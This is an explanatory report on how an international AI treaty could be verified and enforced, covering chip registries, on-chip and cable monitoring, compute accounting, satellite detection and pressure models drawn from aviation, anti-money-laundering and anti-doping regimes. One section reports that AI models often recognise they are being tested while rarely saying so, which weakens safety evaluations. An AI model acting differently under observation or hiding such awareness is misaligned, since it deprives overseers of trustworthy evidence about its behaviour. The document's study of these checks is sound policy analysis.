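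If a government itself broke the treaty, informants would have to rely on that same government's promise to protect them. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's secret nuclear site at Dimona, gave photographs of it to a British newspaper. Israeli agents abducted him in Rome, and he spent 18 years in prison. Israel had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and so wasn't breaking it, but a government hiding a violation would have at least as much reason to punish an informant to deter others. These informants would need to live in another country, and other parties to the treaty could offer them residence in advance. Evaluators employed by the treaty body would be safer, because international inspectors usually have legal immunity for their official work and reporting abroad would be their job.

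## Which checks on AI development work without trusting the regulator?

Most of the checks researchers have proposed for AI treaties can work without a trustworthy regulator, but nearly all need the host government's cooperation. Foreign inspectors can count chips and use instruments to measure what a data centre does, even if the national regulator would prefer not to investigate. If the government keeps the inspectors out, other countries have little more than satellite pictures, sales records for chips made abroad, and their own spies.

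Counting chips is possible today, but proving what they computed is much harder. Most of the technology for that does not yet exist in a form that would withstand a determined state's attempts to defeat it.

### What outsiders need to know

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the problem down into four claims that a treaty partner would want to check:

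- The declared computing work happened as described. The company that reported 35% chip use instead of 40% would fail here.
- The declared work followed the rules, for example because the model passed its tests before release.
- The known data centres did no other large-scale work.
- There are no hidden data centres, or large scattered collections of chips, that could break the rules.

A violator will usually fake the easiest claim. That may be the claim that it has no hidden sites, as with Iraq's nuclear programme. The framework covers only work that takes thousands of high-end chips several months, because checking smaller jobs would mean intruding on far more computers, including personal ones.

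### The six layers

Baker and colleagues describe six largely separate "layers" for checking these claims. Three rely on technology and three on people. A complete version of any layer would cover all four claims, so a treaty could use several as backups for one another.

One technical check uses security features inside the AI chips. "Secure boot" restricts a chip to approved system software, and that software could sign a record of every job, including the code, data and model used. A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on secret data and see only the result. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried this for confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

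On-chip records would show most precisely what the chips did, but such features have a history of security flaws. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of this technology. Engineers often can't fix a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. In a treaty between the United States and China, each side would also have to trust chips that the other may have designed.

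The other two technical layers use separate devices that both sides have examined. Network taps copy a sample of the data that chips exchange, so that an analyst can compare it with the declared work. Sensors measure physical quantities such as power use and temperature, which an analyst uses to estimate how much work the chips did in total. The sensors would be paired with a small, jointly secured computing cluster that reruns random parts of a declared training run to check whether the results match.

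Some of these devices could be added to existing chips. But the best network taps would require manufacturers to redesign hardware next to the chips, and precise sensing might take one device per chip, or millions in all. Using fewer sensors would widen the margin of error, so a small undeclared job could go undetected.

The remaining layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. They rely on large groups being hard to keep quiet. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors meet employees regularly in person, so that a worried engineer doesn't have to seek them out. A government could still use a small, carefully vetted team, and the team it needs may get smaller as AI does more of the engineering.

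Intelligence agencies don't need the host state's permission to monitor AI development. Their findings are hard for third countries to check, but a smaller country might reasonably expect the United States and China to watch each other closely.

Baker and colleagues expect the three layers that rely on people to provide some assurance with little preparation, though how much assurance is unclear. Violators could probably get around the technical layers until there has been substantial research, followed by pilot projects and attempts by expert teams to defeat the devices. Baker and colleagues do not estimate how many years each layer would take.

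### How long would the technology take?

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives a more detailed picture by sorting 20 mechanisms into those that monitor computing, those that verify claims about it and those that enforce rules. Each gets a rating on a four-step scale:

- Deployable now: physical inspection, cloud companies' billing records, export controls, and rough estimates from power use.
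- Near-term, needing engineering but no basic research: chip registries, and software that checks roughly where a chip is by timing its replies to servers in known places. A network for such location checks might cost less than $1 million over several years.
- In need of research: tamper-resistant counters of a chip's operations, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and switches that disable a chip unless it receives regular authorisation.
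- Speculative: a system in which several governments must approve a large training run cryptographically before it can start.

The mechanisms a treaty needs most are mostly in the third group. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip counters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread. If chipmakers started now, the chips would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

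Devices separate from the chip might be ready sooner. One kind is a secure processor in a tamper-resistant case that monitors the chip beside it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimated that engineers could design and test this device in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Those two years have passed, and in April 2026 Ansari still rated such devices as lacking working prototypes. The estimate assumed the work would be funded, and funding has been small.

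*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a simpler device for the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. The device computes a short digital fingerprint of everything that passes through and gives inspectors only the fingerprints. Inspectors can later ask the operator for the original data for any fingerprint, which a separate secure facility checks without showing it to them. If an operator had falsified one record in a thousand, checking 3,200 random records would expose this with a probability of about 96% (1 − 0.999^3200), however many records there were.

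The design also avoids the question of whose chips to trust, because each side can observe the device's output for itself. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration model would cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. The device would make it hard to send the results of a secret job out through those cables, but it wouldn't stop the job from running inside the data centre, and inspectors would still have to watch the building.

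The security a device needs depends on who might attack it. For companies, Ansari suggests that it should be secure enough that tampering costs more than compliance. A state with its own chip laboratories could probably defeat any single device, but it would struggle to defeat thousands without leaving traces. The realistic aim is therefore to make tampering visible, as the seals on nuclear containers do. Inspectors can see the traces only if the government keeps letting them in.

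### Counting chips and finding data centres

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all of the most advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands builds the most advanced machines for printing circuits. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) think that monitors could follow every new chip from the factory to a registered data centre. If that failed, governments could halt production.

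Chips already sold are harder to track. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Better records could probably identify many of the other owners, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect around a million chips to remain unaccounted for. Less is known about where the chips are, since the large data centres that Epoch AI has located contain only about 15% of them.

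Neither a regulator nor its government can alter sales records kept abroad, but those records don't cover chips that a country makes for itself. Experts disagree about how advanced China's chipmaking is. Ansari cites one assessment that its industry is generations behind in key equipment and another that its newest chips are close to recent Western designs. Either way, inspectors would need to enter Chinese factories to count the chips made there, and China's partners could learn less from foreign suppliers as China made more of its own chips.

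Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, this works well for sites above about 10 megawatts, which is enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. In one analysis, a computer program recognised every site above that size and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling units like those on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. A state might be able to hide even a data centre with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though this would be difficult at the upper end of that range. These limits come from public research, and intelligence agencies may do better.

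How much a site of that size matters depends on the treaty's threshold. If each chip performs 10^15 operations a second at 40% utilisation, 10,000 chips would need about 290 days to reach 10^26 operations. With that threshold, inspectors would have most of a year to find such a site. A thousand chips would need almost eight years, so inspectors could largely ignore sites that small. But Yudkowsky and Soares's draft treaty bans training above 10^24 operations, which 10,000 chips would reach in about three days and 1,000 chips in 29.

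Electricity records can help narrow the search for hidden data centres, but steel mills, smelters and cryptocurrency mines also draw a lot of power day and night. The records belong to utilities in the host state, and a government that wanted to hide a data centre could tell its utility what to report.

### How large a discrepancy justifies an inspection?

For a declared data centre, outsiders can compare the work it could have done with the work the operator reports. The possible computation is:

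chips × speed × utilisation × time

Suppose a state declares a site with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. If the chips run at 40% of full speed, the site could do about 3.1 × 10^26 operations in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds). The operator declares 2.0 × 10^26, for answering customers' questions and training small models. The undeclared 1.1 × 10^26 would be enough for a secret training run above the treaty's threshold of 10^26.

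Some gap is normal because nobody knows the true utilisation exactly. A typical error of 10% of the site's possible computation would be 3.1 × 10^25 operations. As with plutonium, the inspectors can set an alarm threshold that an honest operator would exceed only one time in twenty, which here is about 5.1 × 10^25 operations. The actual gap is twice that, so the inspectors have good reason to ask questions.

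The operator might say that the chips were idle for about a third of the time. Electricity use can test this claim. At 10 megawatts per 10,000 chips, the site would use about 216 gigawatt-hours in 90 days if the chips were always busy. If an idle chip draws a third as much power as a busy one, the site would use about 165 gigawatt-hours under the operator's account. A sealed meter reading of 210 gigawatt-hours would make that account very doubtful and, under a sensibly drafted treaty, would justify sending inspectors.

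The inspectors might still find an innocent explanation, such as badly written software that keeps chips busy and hot while doing little useful work. They could rerun samples of the declared jobs on the same type of chip. If the jobs should have taken 58 days and the operator says they took 90, the other 32 days need explaining. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors who remain unsure could demand more intrusive checks or a temporary pause at the site.

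The method gets weaker as data centres grow, because the error grows with them while the threshold stays the same. The table uses the same illustrative assumptions throughout.

| Chips at the site | Possible computation in 90 days | Gap that sets off the alarm | Chance of noticing a hidden run of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100,000** | 3.1 × 10^26 | 5.1 × 10^25 | 94% |
| **200,000** | 6.2 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 49% |
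| **1,000,000** | 3.1 × 10^27 | 5.1 × 10^26 | 9% |

Monthly accounts would raise the last figure to about 25% if the hidden run fitted into one month. The largest sites would therefore also need network taps or other detailed checks.

This accounting would also miss the company that understated its chip use, because the company hid only about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, well within the error. Rerunning part of the training would be more likely to expose the company, because the number of operations depends mainly on the size of the model and the amount of data, regardless of what the company reports about its chips. Inspectors would need the real model, data and code, and a secure place to run them.

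### Testing a model that suspects a test

A treaty that requires safety tests also needs a way to check the results. Scher and Thiergart identify three difficulties: inspectors have to be sure they are testing the model the company will release, neither side must be able to steal secrets during the test, and the test has to measure what matters. Confidential Computing may eventually solve most of the first two problems, but better hardware would not help with the third.

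AI models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Britain's AI Security Institute warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

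The 96% figure doesn't mean that 96% of the results are wrong, because a model that suspects a test may still behave normally. Cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses a more worrying number. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states and linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. But Cheema objects that Anthropic didn't report how large the effect on behaviour was or whether it made the model look safer or more dangerous.

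Reading what a model writes may not reveal the problem either. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that an earlier model, Opus 4.6, correctly identified tests 80% of the time but mentioned this in only 2.3% of interactions. This could mislead a fully independent regulator in the same way as a captured one. For now, a passed test is better evidence of how a model behaved under observation than of how it will behave after release.

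### Which checks survive obstruction?

In the table below, an obstructive regulator is one that delays, withholds files or ignores violations while its government still honours the treaty. The answers in that column assume the treaty gives inspectors their own right to enter sites and receive data. If inspectors have to go through the regulator, most of those answers change to no. In the last column, the whole government obstructs.

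| Method | What does it measure? | How ready is it? | What does it need from the host state? | Does it work if the regulator obstructs? | Does it work if the government obstructs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chip sales and supply records** | Number and owners of chips | Trade data now; full registry soon | Nothing for imported chips; entry to factories for domestic ones | Yes | Only for imported chips |
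| **Satellite images** | Location of large data centres | Now, above about 10 megawatts | Nothing | Yes | Yes, unless the site is well hidden |
| **Power data** | Rough level of activity | Now | Honest utility records or a sealed meter | Yes | No |
| **Data-centre inspection** | Number of chips, layout and signs of tampering | Now | Entry | Yes | No |
| **Devices beside chips or on cables** | Data traffic, power use and total work | Demonstration within months for one design; years for most | Entry and installation | Yes, once installed | No, though removing them would be visible |
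| **Features inside chips** | Which jobs the chips ran | About five and a half to eight years for widespread counters | Installation of new chips | Yes | Possibly, if chips stop without foreign authorisation |
| **Reruns of declared training** | Whether the declaration is true | Needs research | Honest records and access to models and code | Yes | No |
| **Model testing** | Abilities and behaviour | Now, with serious limits | Access to the right model | Yes | Only for models that outsiders can use |
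| **Interviews and whistleblowers** | What employees know | Now | Access to staff and legal protection | Partly, since staff may fear the regulator | Rarely |
| **Foreign intelligence** | Potentially anything | Now | Nothing | Yes | Yes, but with uncertain results |

A chip that needs regular authorisation from abroad to keep working may be the only technical check that could restrain even a hostile government, provided that the lock withstood tampering. In one design, the chip would drop to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expired. But governments would be reluctant to build their economies and armies on chips that foreigners could switch off, and they might make their own instead.

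### Less computation, more hiding places

As developers need less computation to reach a given AI ability, a treaty has to lower its computing threshold and cover smaller data centres, which are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten compare controlling known sites, tracking new chips and finding hidden capacity. They expect the search for hidden capacity to fail first as the threshold falls, because it depends on visible traces, which are smaller at smaller sites.

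Training is also becoming easier to spread over many places. Ansari notes that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) across several continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are small by frontier standards, and it is unclear whether the technique can scale to the largest ones. If it can, counting chips will be a better safeguard than looking for large data centers.

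A limit on training also leaves out the computation used to run a model. Letting a model work longer on a problem can make it considerably more capable without further training. Enforcing a treaty that also limited how people run models would require distinguishing running from training, and harmful uses from ordinary ones. Software has distinguished AI training from other work with 95% accuracy, but only where operators had no reason to disguise what they were doing. Nobody has systematically tested whether it still works when they try to.

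Secrecy limits all of these checks. Companies fear losing their models and methods, and armed forces have even more to hide. Reporting only fingerprints or a pass or fail protects secrets better than opening the files, but it makes an odd result harder to investigate. Disclosing the location of data centres may be less of a problem, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

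### Are the checks ready for a treaty now?

Researchers agree more about the state of verification technology than about whether governments should wait for it. Scher and Thiergart write that the vast majority of the approaches they studied need years of research, but they think countries could probably verify many agreements even if they had to start very soon, because access can often replace technology. For example, an inspector who can walk around a data centre, count the chips and install cameras doesn't need chips that report their location.

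*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require operators to switch off chips if the available methods can't show that they are not doing banned work. Inspectors or approved instruments would have to check that the chips stay off. Immature verification technology would therefore make the treaty more expensive, but still verifiable. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise treat a complete shutdown as the reliable last resort for a monitored site.

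Baker and colleagues are more cautious. They think research must progress significantly before states can be confident about large-scale AI work. Ansari adds that the necessary control over chip production may weaken as more countries learn to make advanced chips, which is a reason not to delay that research.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the more basic objection that AI has no equivalent of the physical measurements behind nuclear arms control. Under the 1987 missile treaty, for example, inspectors could use neutron readings to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. No instrument can show in advance that an AI system will do harm. This is a strong objection to relying on safety tests, but a weaker one to counting chips or checking that they are switched off.

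Whether the verification technology is ready depends on what the treaty requires. A halt to large training runs at declared sites is probably verifiable now, if governments accept inspectors and the cost of idle chips. That cost would be enormous, because the same data centres also serve customers, and it would give governments more reason to cheat or refuse. A milder rule, such as testing every model trained with more than 10^26 operations before release, would cost much less, but it requires proof of what the chips did and what the model can do, which the technology isn't ready to provide.

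A long halt might also require limits on research into more efficient training. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 ways to check such limits, including reviews of training code, whistleblowers and search warrants, but notes that some are not ready and others may prove undesirable. Search warrants would normally depend on the host state's courts and police, so using them would again require trust in its institutions.

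Governments could start with chip registers, sealed electricity meters, staff interviews and a right to inspect within days, then install better devices as these pass their trials. The treaty should also make refusing an inspection itself a violation, as Baker and colleagues suggest. Otherwise, a government that kept inspectors out could argue indefinitely that nobody had proved a violation.

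## Can outside pressure make a government enforce the rules?

Outside pressure can make a government enforce the rules if other countries control something it needs and are willing to withhold it. Governments have used such pressure in aviation and finance for decades, mostly on small and middle-sized countries. It would be far less reliable against the United States or China, because both can retaliate.

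In aviation and finance, foreign experts judge how well a country's regulator does its job and give little weight to its independence. If the regulator does poorly, the country can lose flights or investment. This approach suits AI because neither the US nor the Chinese government is likely to give up control of its regulators.

### Grading aviation regulators

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, has audited national aviation regulators since 1999. Its auditors look at eight parts of a country's safety system, from the aviation law and the agency's staffing to inspections and the handling of safety problems. Until 2025 they used a list of 790 questions. A country's score is the percentage of applicable questions it answers satisfactorily.

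The requirements cover funding, qualified staff and conflicts of interest, but not protection from ministers. According to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*, the average score of 159 countries rose from 62.5% in 2014 to 68.7% in 2024. The score for qualified staff rose by almost 15 points, but the score for resolving safety problems, which includes enforcement, rose by only 2 points, from 55.1% to 57.1%. Governments apparently find it easier to train inspectors than to resolve the problems those inspectors identify.

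ICAO has no power to ground a country's airlines, so the penalties come from other governments. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rates each country's safety oversight rather than its individual airlines, according to the agency's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*. Airlines from a country in Category 2, the failing rating, can't start or expand services to the United States. In April 2025 the FAA had Bangladesh in Category 2 and China in Category 1. China's aviation regulator belongs to the transport ministry and has no independence from the Party leadership, so a regulator can evidently pass without being independent.

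The European Union bans individual airlines and sometimes every airline from a country. In June 2026 it removed all Kyrgyz airlines from its list of banned airlines, citing 20 years of progress in oversight, according to the European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026). The list includes 154 airlines, 126 of them from 16 countries with inadequate oversight, according to a copy of the press release on Kurzy.cz, a Czech financial site. A well-run airline can therefore lose access to Europe because its country's regulator is weak, which gives it a reason to lobby for a stricter one.

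### Thailand's ten-year recovery

*Evaluation of the Country Portfolio of Thailand* (Farice and Tayyab, 2024) reports that Thailand's ICAO score fell from 80% in 2005 to 34% in 2015. The auditors were especially worried about how Thailand licensed airlines. ICAO red-flagged Thailand on its website in June 2015, and the FAA downgraded the country later that year. Thailand had a lot to lose, because air transport and spending by tourists arriving by air made up about 15.5% of its economy in 2019.

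One government department in Thailand had both regulated aviation and run airports. In October 2015 Thailand moved the regulatory work to a new autonomous agency, which then made all international airlines apply for their licences again, according to CAAT's *ICAO Effective Implementation Score of Thailand increased to 65.07% after ICVM* (2019). ICAO removed the red flag in October 2017. The FAA restored the Category 1 rating only in April 2025, after Thailand had corrected another 36 problems, according to VnExpress' *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating* (2025).

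Pressure over performance gave Thailand a more independent regulator, but the improvement was uneven. In 2023 the country scored 62% overall but only 22% for resolving safety problems. Recovery also took a decade, which would be too slow for an AI treaty because a poorly supervised company could train many dangerous models in the meantime.

### The money-laundering grey list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Its evaluators check whether a country has the required laws and whether they achieve 11 practical outcomes, such as convicting money launderers. The FATF puts countries with serious weaknesses on a "grey list" if they promise to fix them and on a "black list" if they don't cooperate. Grey-listing carries no formal restrictions, but foreign banks often respond by checking payments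 more closely or dropping customers.

*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) estimates that grey-listing reduces money flowing into a country by between 1.3% and 2.6% of quarterly GDP. For a country that produces $25 billion a quarter, this would be $325 million to $650 million. The losses fall mainly on emerging and developing economies. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) estimated a much larger average fall of 7.6% of GDP, while several older studies found little or no effect. The more recent studies find that grey-listing reduces inflows, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

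Lagarda and Verastegui did not try to measure money laundering, and less investment doesn't mean less of it. They cite critics who argue that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance, in which governments pass the required laws but change little in practice. A 2022 FATF review found that the share of countries with satisfactory laws and rules had risen from 36% to 76% in a decade, but that many countries still applied them poorly. Since late 2025, FATF evaluations have put more weight on results.

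A government could respond to an AI treaty the same way, by copying a model law and opening an agency that never checks training logs. Evaluators could guard against this by retesting some of the AI models the agency had approved, much as engineering colleges rechecked auditors' readings in Gujarat.

Countries also need to gain something from reform. According to Lagarda and Verastegui, countries that leave the grey list recover only 40–70% of the inflows they lost, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships. A government that expects to remain under suspicion after it reforms has less reason to do so.

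### Russia's anti-doping agency

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) sets the rules that national anti-doping agencies apply to athletes. In November 2015 it declared Russia's agency, RUSADA, non-compliant because of a doping scheme organised by the Russian state. It reinstated RUSADA in September 2018, on the condition that Russia hand over authentic data from its Moscow laboratory.

Russia let WADA copy the data in January 2019. WADA's investigators compared this copy with one WADA already had from a whistleblower and found that someone had deleted and altered evidence of doping. WADA then called for four years of sanctions, which RUSADA disputed.

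In December 2020 the Court of Arbitration for Sport found "deliberate, sophisticated and brazen" alterations, as Cyclingnews' *CAS slams Russia doping scheme as 'cover up of cover-up'* reported. But the judges reduced the sanctions to two years, partly to encourage the next generation of Russian athletes. They also softened a demand that athletes prove the data did not implicate them, according to *RUSADA Comments* (2021). Russians could still compete as neutrals, and they won 71 medals at the Tokyo Olympics under the initials of the Russian Olympic Committee.

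RUSADA was the legal defendant, although WADA never accused it of altering the data (Sports Integrity Initiative, 2021). RUSADA said it had no jurisdiction over the laboratory's data, according to Athletics Illustrated. Its director, Yuri Ganus, had publicly condemned the manipulation. He lost his job in August 2020 over alleged financial irregularities, which he denied.

Foreign pressure on RUSADA was partly misdirected, because even a cooperative agency couldn't hand over evidence that other Russian authorities controlled. An AI treaty should hold the state responsible, particularly if the missing logs belong to an army or an intelligence service. WADA also needed the whistleblower's copy of the data to prove tampering. Inspectors could prepare for similar tampering by storing digital fingerprints of training logs abroad as the company creates them.

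### Certifying countries for AI

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed a similar system for AI. An International AI Organization would certify countries, not companies, after checking their laws and their ability to enforce them. In one version of the standards, each country would license developers, large data centres and any model trained with more than 10^24 operations. Leaving national regulators to deal with the companies would help protect trade secrets, but the organisation could monitor companies for countries that lacked the staff.

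Certified countries would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling those countries advanced chips and other inputs. To remain certified, a country would have to put these restrictions into its own law. Governments would then need to agree in order to avoid punishing a violator, whereas normally each is tempted to let others bear the cost of punishment. The plan's weakness, as Trager and colleagues acknowledge, is that the departure of one large market could set off a chain of departures.

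Import bans would also be hard to apply. A customs officer can turn away a banned chemical, but can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. Open-weight models are even harder to control, because copies stay in use after the developer's country loses its certificate. The plan covers only civilian AI, so a government could train a forbidden model for its army and stay certified.

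No government appears to have adopted the proposal. Papers still cite it, including one by Scholefield and colleagues and, more recently, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). The September 2026 appeal by Finland, Norway and others asks for common standards and verification, but not for trade restrictions. One obstacle is probably that there is not yet an agreed standard to certify against. ICAO wrote aviation standards for about half a century before it began its audits.

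### Chips as leverage

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so governments have some experience with the export side of the plan. But these controls aim to preserve a technological lead, and China can't escape them by regulating its developers well. They would encourage compliance with a treaty only if the United States offered to relax them in return.

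Smuggling weakens the controls. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Huang said Nvidia had complied with the controls. *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Nvidia was investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer, but had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China. The Justice Department is also investigating.

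American lawmakers also worry that Chinese companies can rent restricted chips remotely. A treaty that punished a country only by stopping chip deliveries would not prevent this, so the treaty would also need to cover cloud services in other countries.

Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, reports that a Republican senator is demanding letters that would show what the Commerce Department, which enforces the controls, told Nvidia about chips reaching China. In December 2025, Trump also said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue. If a government can buy access to chips, the threat of losing that access for breaking a treaty is less convincing.

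China has leverage as well. In October 2025 it announced broad controls on rare earths, the metals that manufacturers need for magnets, electronics and weapons. Within weeks China and the United States reached a truce. China suspended those controls for a year, and the United States suspended a rule extending its export restrictions to many Chinese subsidiaries.

China's own chip production further reduces its dependence on foreign chips. According to press reports in September 2025, Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading AI chips in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025. Beijing has also discouraged some purchases of American chips. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and remote shutdown features in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had them. Such features could help verify a treaty, but they also give China another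 reason to buy Chinese chips.

Even a perfect embargo would work slowly, because a country keeps the chips it already has. Under the earlier assumptions, a million chips could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about three days. An embargo could limit what a government trained in later years, but it would probably come too late to stop the violation that prompted it.

### What if the United States or China breaks the rules?

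Existing systems have been lenient towards both countries. In 2016 FATF evaluators gave the United States their lowest rating for transparency about who owns companies, but the FATF did not put the country on its grey list. Congress later required companies to tell the Treasury who owned them, and in 2024 the FATF raised the rating. A year later the Treasury exempted all American companies from the requirement.

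In early 2021, 23 Chinese swimmers tested positive for a banned heart drug. China's anti-doping agency cleared them after the public security ministry reported traces of the drug in their hotel's kitchen. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) doubted that it could disprove this explanation and did not appeal. An outside reviewer later found its decision reasonable, but the United States withheld its $3.6 million contribution to WADA for 2024. The kitchen may well have been the source, but WADA had to rely on an investigation by the Chinese state, and the United States put pressure on WADA instead of China.

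Other countries could in theory exclude the United States from the chip trade, because essential suppliers are in the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. But all three rely on American military protection and would be very reluctant to join an embargo. European countries could more plausibly refuse to let an American company sell an untested model to their citizens. That would cost the company money, but it wouldn't stop the American government from using the model.

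Reciprocal suspension is more believable between the United States and China. If China trained a forbidden model, the United States could resume its own training, which it would probably want to do anyway. The law of treaties allows this kind of response to a serious breach, but suspension can easily end the agreement. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the 1987 missile treaty, which Russia denied. Both countries suspended their obligations in early 2019, and the treaty ended that August. An AI treaty could allow a smaller first step, such as letting the injured country do one extra training run, under inspection, of the same size as the violator's.

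Benefits can work better than threats when compliance is expensive. In 1995 Russia admitted that it would miss the Montreal Protocol's deadline for phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals. The other parties restricted Russia's exports of these chemicals, while foreign donors helped pay to close its factories. Russia stopped producing CFCs, the main chemicals involved, by the end of 2000. However, Russia was short of money, and substitutes for CFCs already existed. Neither the United States nor China needs aid, so the main benefit either could receive is the other's restraint. Smaller benefits might include easier access to chips, joint safety research and shared warnings about dangerous models.

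Domestic pressure doesn't require another country to risk a trade war. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) shows senators from both parties questioning Huang, and Elizabeth Warren asking why the government had let Nvidia put national security at risk. A treaty body could encourage such questions by publishing its findings. But Congress had an obvious reason to worry about chips reaching a rival, and it might be more forgiving of an American violation that put the United States ahead. In China, similar pressure would have to come mainly from inside the Party.

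If either power seriously violated the treaty, the other would therefore most likely respond by suspending its own compliance. That threat could deter a government that valued the other's restraint more than its own forbidden model, but not one that expected the model to give it a decisive lead. No other country seems able to impose a penalty large enough to deter such a government.

### Acting on uncertain evidence

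A penalty can do harm if the accused country is innocent. In March 2003 the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme, and its inspectors wanted more time. The United States and Britain invaded that month, partly because of alleged weapons of mass destruction. Investigators later found that Iraq had no active nuclear weapons programme.

False alarms would be common under an AI treaty. The accounting method described earlier would wrongly flag 5% of honest data centres every 90 days, so 50 honest sites would produce about ten false alarms a year. The table shows how strong a sign of cheating one alarm would be if one site in ten were hiding a forbidden training run.

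| Chips at the site | Chance of an alarm if the site is cheating | Share of alarms that are genuine | Penalty needed to deter, compared with the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100,000** | 94% | 68% | 1.1 times |
| **200,000** | 49% | 52% | 2.3 times |
| **1,000,000** | 9% | 17% | 25 times |

The last column assumes that other countries punish every alarm. A government would then risk punishment even if it complied, so only the extra risk from cheating would deter it. At the largest sites, that extra risk is four percentage points (9% minus 5%), so the penalty would have to be 25 times the gain to deter cheating. Punishing on weak evidence therefore hurts governments that comply and makes compliance less attractive.

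Governments also have political reasons to exaggerate or ignore an alarm. A rival might want an excuse to stop selling chips, while an ally might accept any explanation. The treaty could reduce this problem by specifying what follows an alarm. For example, the host state might have three days to explain the discrepancy and then a week to admit inspectors, and face penalties only if it refused or a violation was confirmed. Other countries could hold back new chip deliveries in the meantime, since they could release them quickly if the alarm proved false.
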